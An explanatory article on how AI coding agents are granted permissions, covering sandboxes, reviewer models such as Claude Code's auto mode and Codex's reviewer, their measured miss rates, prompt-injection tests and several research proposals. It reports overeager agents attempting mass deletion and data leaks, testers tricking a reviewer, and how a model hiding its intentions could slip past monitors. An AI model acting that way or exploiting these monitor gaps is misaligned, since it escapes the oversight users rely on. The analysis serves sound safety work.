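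A sandbox doesn't require an estimate of the agent's error rate, because the computer blocks any action outside the sandbox. The sandbox limits where mistakes can do harm but doesn't make them less frequent. An agent could still ruin every file in its own folder, and the user would need backups or version control to recover them.

### A second model as the reviewer

Both Codex and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can now send the remaining approval requests to another AI model instead of a person. OpenAI calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant" in its developer documentation, because the sandbox keeps the same limits. But the swap changes "act on approval" to acting without a person's approval, which is what an autonomy permission measures.

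The reviewing model approved 713 of the 720 requests in OpenAI's example and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

Claude Code's version, called auto mode, sorts actions into three tiers. As Anthropic first described it:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, go ahead. So do actions on the user's own list of exceptions, except where an entry is so broad that it would let the agent run any code.
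2. Edits to files inside the project go ahead, because version control lets the user review them.
3. A classifier (here, a second language model) checks everything else, including shell commands and web requests.

The classifier checks each action against more than twenty rules prohibiting actions such as mass deletion, switching off logs and sending internal data elsewhere. It then checks whether the user authorised the action. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision.

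The check has two stages. A fast filter decides whether to block each action, erring towards blocking, and the model then reviews whatever the filter flags, using step-by-step reasoning. The filter alone blocks 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of dangerous ones that an overeager agent attempted. Adding the second stage cuts false alarms to 0.4% but raises misses to 17%. In signal detection terms, with "block" as the "yes" response, d′ rises from about 2.9 to 3.6, which means the classifier is better at distinguishing dangerous actions from harmless ones. The criterion c moves from about −0.1 to 0.8, which means it is also much more biased towards allowing actions.

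Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If one action in a thousand is dangerous (an invented figure), the second look is worthwhile unless a miss is more than about 780 times as bad. A false alarm usually causes one retry, and losing a company's database could easily be 780 times worse than that. But auto mode also hands control back to the user after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. With the filter alone, a session of harmless actions would reach twenty refusals after about 235 checks, so false alarms would become much more disruptive in long sessions.

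### How much the reviewing models miss

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports further tests, and OpenAI has published similar ones for Codex:

| Reviewer | Test | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 52 real actions by overeager agents | 17% |
| Claude Code | 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Claude Code | 1,053 dangerous commands, also shown to people | 11% |
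| Claude Code | Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, a safety company, after improvements | 7% |
| Codex | Artificial actions by overeager agents | 9.7% |
| Codex | Artificial prompt injections of three kinds | 0.7% |

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page. The tests used different cases, so their results can't be used to compare the products' safety, but they show that one reviewer can have very different miss rates for different dangers. When OpenAI added cases of destructive deletion and data tampering to its prompt injection test, the reviewer's miss rate rose from 0.7% to 9.8%. Trębacz and colleagues explain that the reviewer allowed most of the missed cases because it judged them not serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed.

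The false-alarm rates need similar care because they are shares of different things. OpenAI's reviewer refused 0.9% of the requests that users had approved, which is 0.07% of all Codex's actions. Anthropic's 0.4% is a share of 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents. OpenAI also counts every refusal of a user-approved request as a mistake, but if users approve requests out of habit, some of those refusals were correct.

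The most realistic test in the table is also the smallest, with 52 real cases. The 95% Wilson interval for its 17% miss rate runs from about 9% to 30%, and that uncertainty could change which permission the shop grants. Suppose a reviewing model caught 83% of the agent's wrong deletions at almost no cost. The error rate would fall from 0.5% to 0.085%, and adding a clerk's check would save $1.13 per deletion but cost $1.50. If the model caught only 70%, the clerk's check would save $2 per deletion, more than it costs.

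In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every change it tried did more harm than good.

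### Comparing the model with people

Anthropic made auto mode the default for many Claude Code users in August 2026, partly because of a study with 1,053 paid testers. During a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked the command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode's classifier blocked it 89% of the time.

In the same data, these testers would have added little as a second check, since they blocked only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed (5%). But they were working in a test environment with nothing of their own at stake, and a developer looking after a real product might be more careful. In its earlier account, Anthropic accepted that auto mode is arguably a step back for someone who reads every request closely.

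Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged as suspicious, Anthropic also found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 2.4% of those in auto mode and 6.3% of those where people approved each action. The comparison included only flagged sessions, so these figures aren't error rates for ordinary use. People who choose auto mode may also give their agents different work, which could explain some of the difference.

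Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection attacks in 72 scenarios, each run ten times. None of the 720 attacks worked against any of three Claude models in auto mode, whereas 5.83% worked against GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's reviewer. This result may be due mostly to the Claude models themselves, since only 0.09% of attacks worked on Anthropic's latest models without auto mode. Trajectory Labs left out the safeguards in each company's own browser tools, and OpenAI has since updated its reviewer. If all 720 attempts were independent, the true success rate against a Claude model in auto mode could still be as high as 0.4%. If repeats of a scenario always gave the same result, the test would amount to only 72 trials, and the limit would be 4%.

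Neither company treats its reviewer as a guarantee of safety. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers tricked OpenAI's reviewer into approving commands it should have refused. They also warn that it offers little protection from a model that hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look safe or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer does not check actions.

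Personal agents have begun to use the same combination of rules and reviewers. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes always-on agents called dots. Users define what a dot may do on its own, and a separate check runs before it acts.

### Five proposals for setting permissions

Researchers have proposed more systematic ways to decide what an agent may do. Feng and colleagues define levels of autonomy that run from the user as operator to the user as observer. They recommend the lowest level for high-stakes expert work because mistakes there have serious consequences. They also suggest autonomy certificates, which an outside body would issue to an agent's developer to describe how the agent behaves. Other developers could check the certificate before connecting their own agents to that one. It could show that an agent consults its user before acting,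 but it wouldn't record the agent's errors in each task category.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, bases delegation on the characteristics of the task. It lists eleven, including how serious a failure would be, how easily the result can be checked, and whether it can be undone. A task that software can check, such as a mathematical proof, can go to even an untrusted agent. A task with irreversible effects, such as a financial trade, needs stricter limits on the agent's authority than drafting an email does. The paper also calls for trust to match the agent's true abilities, but it doesn't set a maximum error rate for each category of task. The shop's rule also depends on reversibility, through the loss per error, and on ease of checking, through the cost of a review.

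A third proposal comes from the oil company ExxonMobil. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) give each agent a capability level from C1 to C5, which sets its highest possible permission level, from A1 to A5. Reviewers start at that permission level and move down until the risk is acceptable. If even A1 is too risky, the developers have to redesign the system. At A3, an agent can act under supervision if a person approves the action, someone can reverse it, or another safeguard limits the harm. Saving changes to a code repository would count as reversible, but sending control commands to a chemical plant would not.

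This process does not require measured error rates. Zheng and colleagues avoid tying the levels to benchmarks because benchmarks go out of date quickly. That keeps the scale stable, but an agent that can plan and use tools may reach C4 whether it gets 1% or 20% of its work wrong. The company's risk questionnaire would have to detect that difference.

Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested a system that grants permissions afresh for each task. An agent gets access to a database, say, only if three checks agree:

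1. Its department may use the database at all.
2. A classifier that reads the task description predicts that the task needs it.
3. Company policy doesn't forbid the combination of permissions requested.

The classifier must be more confident to grant a riskier permission. In the recommended version, the confidence threshold is 0.8 for the riskiest group of permissions, 0.6 for the middle group and 0.4 for the safest.

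On 100 test tasks from an invented company, the department limits alone removed 27.9% of the risk-weighted access an agent would have with every permission. Adding the classifier raised the figure to 84.4%. That figure includes access the agent needed, and 21% of tasks lost at least one necessary permission. Noyan had decided in advance that more than 10% would be too many for real use. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused needed permissions less often but granted too many, and neither model met the full standard at any of the six settings tested.

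Three of the fifteen permissions accounted for 58% of the cases in which the classifier granted too much. When Noyan replaced the classifier with a fixed list for sending external email, the share of tasks that lost a needed permission fell from 21% to 18%, and the classifier's precision also improved. This comes closest to setting permissions by measured error rate, but the rate measures how well the classifier predicts that an agent needs to send an email, not how often the agent will send the wrong one.

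The last proposal, *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026), makes permission depend on current evidence. A person or organisation sets the most an agent may ever do, and within that limit the agent may do only what valid and relevant evidence supports. Suppose a company has tested a trading agent in calm markets. If prices start to swing wildly, the test results are still genuine but no longer apply, so the system might lower the agent's trading limits or require approval, even though the agent hasn't changed. The system can restore the agent's authority when better evidence arrives.

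The system assigns a new number to each change in the agent's authority. If the agent queued an order under number 41 and its limits have since changed under number 42, the system rejects the order and requires a new authorisation. With only periodic reviews, the outdated order could go through before the next review.

A measured error rate could be part of the evidence, but the operator has to specify in its policy how low the rate must be. Shajari tested the mechanism in a simulated trading system, where it cut, restored and enforced authority as designed, but did not test whether it reduces losses.

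### Amazon's scores and tiers

*Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, from Amazon's cloud company, AWS, describes a design that relies much more on the agent's record. The document explains what customers can build with AWS's own products, and it contains no results from use.

Every agent starts in the lowest tier, however well it did in tests. It gets a score from 0 to 100 based on its last 50 actions. Accuracy counts for 25% of the score, safety, consistency and compliance for 20% each, and efficiency for 15%.

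| Tier | Score | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Probation | 0–40 | Read and list |
| Supervised | 41–70 | Write, with a person approving high-risk actions |
| Trusted | 71–90 | Execute and modify, with unusual actions flagged for review |
| Autonomous | 91–100 | Everything, with checks only afterwards |

To move up, an agent has to stay above the promotion threshold, which is five points above the bottom of the new tier, for all 50 actions. It moves down at once if its safety score drops below a separate minimum or the system detects a prompt injection. The gap between the two thresholds stops an agent on the boundary from switching back and forth between tiers.

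The design includes several good safeguards. The system plants test cases with known correct behaviour among the real work, and software outside the agent enforces its tier. A new version of an agent can't go into use if it makes even one unauthorised tool call during simulated attacks. If one agent delegates to another, the lower of their tiers applies, so an agent can't gain authority by passing a task to a more trusted one.

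However, the score covers the whole agent, so it has the same weakness as the shop's 97.4%. Only 1% of the shop's requests are deletions, so a run of 50 actions would contain none 61% of the time. The agent could gain permission to delete accounts by answering order questions well. An agent on probation can only read data, so its probation record is also weak evidence of how well it writes data.

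If accuracy means the share of tasks done correctly, the weights also let an agent with full marks for everything else enter the top tier with an accuracy of 84% and stay there until its accuracy falls below 64%. Even 50 actions without a mistake would only show that the error rate is probably below about 6%, which is far too high for deletions.

AWS says customers can change the scoring model and thresholds. The shop could keep a separate score for each category, over a much longer run of actions, and use AWS's system to enforce the results.

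### The record or the damage

These designs differ on whether an agent's permissions should depend on its measured record or on how much damage an action could do, regardless of that record. Amazon's tiers depend mostly on the record, while Mistral's list and ExxonMobil's levels depend mostly on the possible damage. An operator can often judge the possible damage before the agent has done anything. A useful record takes longer to build and may no longer apply after a model update.

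But ignoring the record is wasteful. A rule based only on damage would treat the shop's old agent, which got 20% of deletions wrong, the same as the new one, which gets 0.5% wrong. Strict rules can also lead people to switch them off. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of internal users had exempted every command beginning with "python", which lets an agent do almost anything.

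The cost rule uses both possible damage and the agent's record, and it suggests that damage should decide almost everything at first, with the record counting for more as it grows. Before any testing, the shop can't rule out that the agent is always wrong. If a $1.50 review catches two thirds of errors, the shop should then let the agent act alone only where a mistake costs less than $2.25. After 105 error-free cases in a category, that limit rises to about $80.

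This works for ordinary mistakes but not for attacks. An attacker looks for cases that the agent or its reviewer handles badly, and thousands of correct actions on ordinary requests are poor evidence about those cases. Anthropic therefore has a category of actions that auto mode should never approve, even if the user asks, which includes sending code or secrets to outsiders. In its earlier tests, the classifier missed about one in eighteen attempted leaks, a smaller share than it missed of overeager actions, so the strictest rule applies where the measured miss rate was lower. The rule still depends on the classifier recognising a leak. A sandbox without network access would block any leak that needed the network, but it would also block useful uploads.
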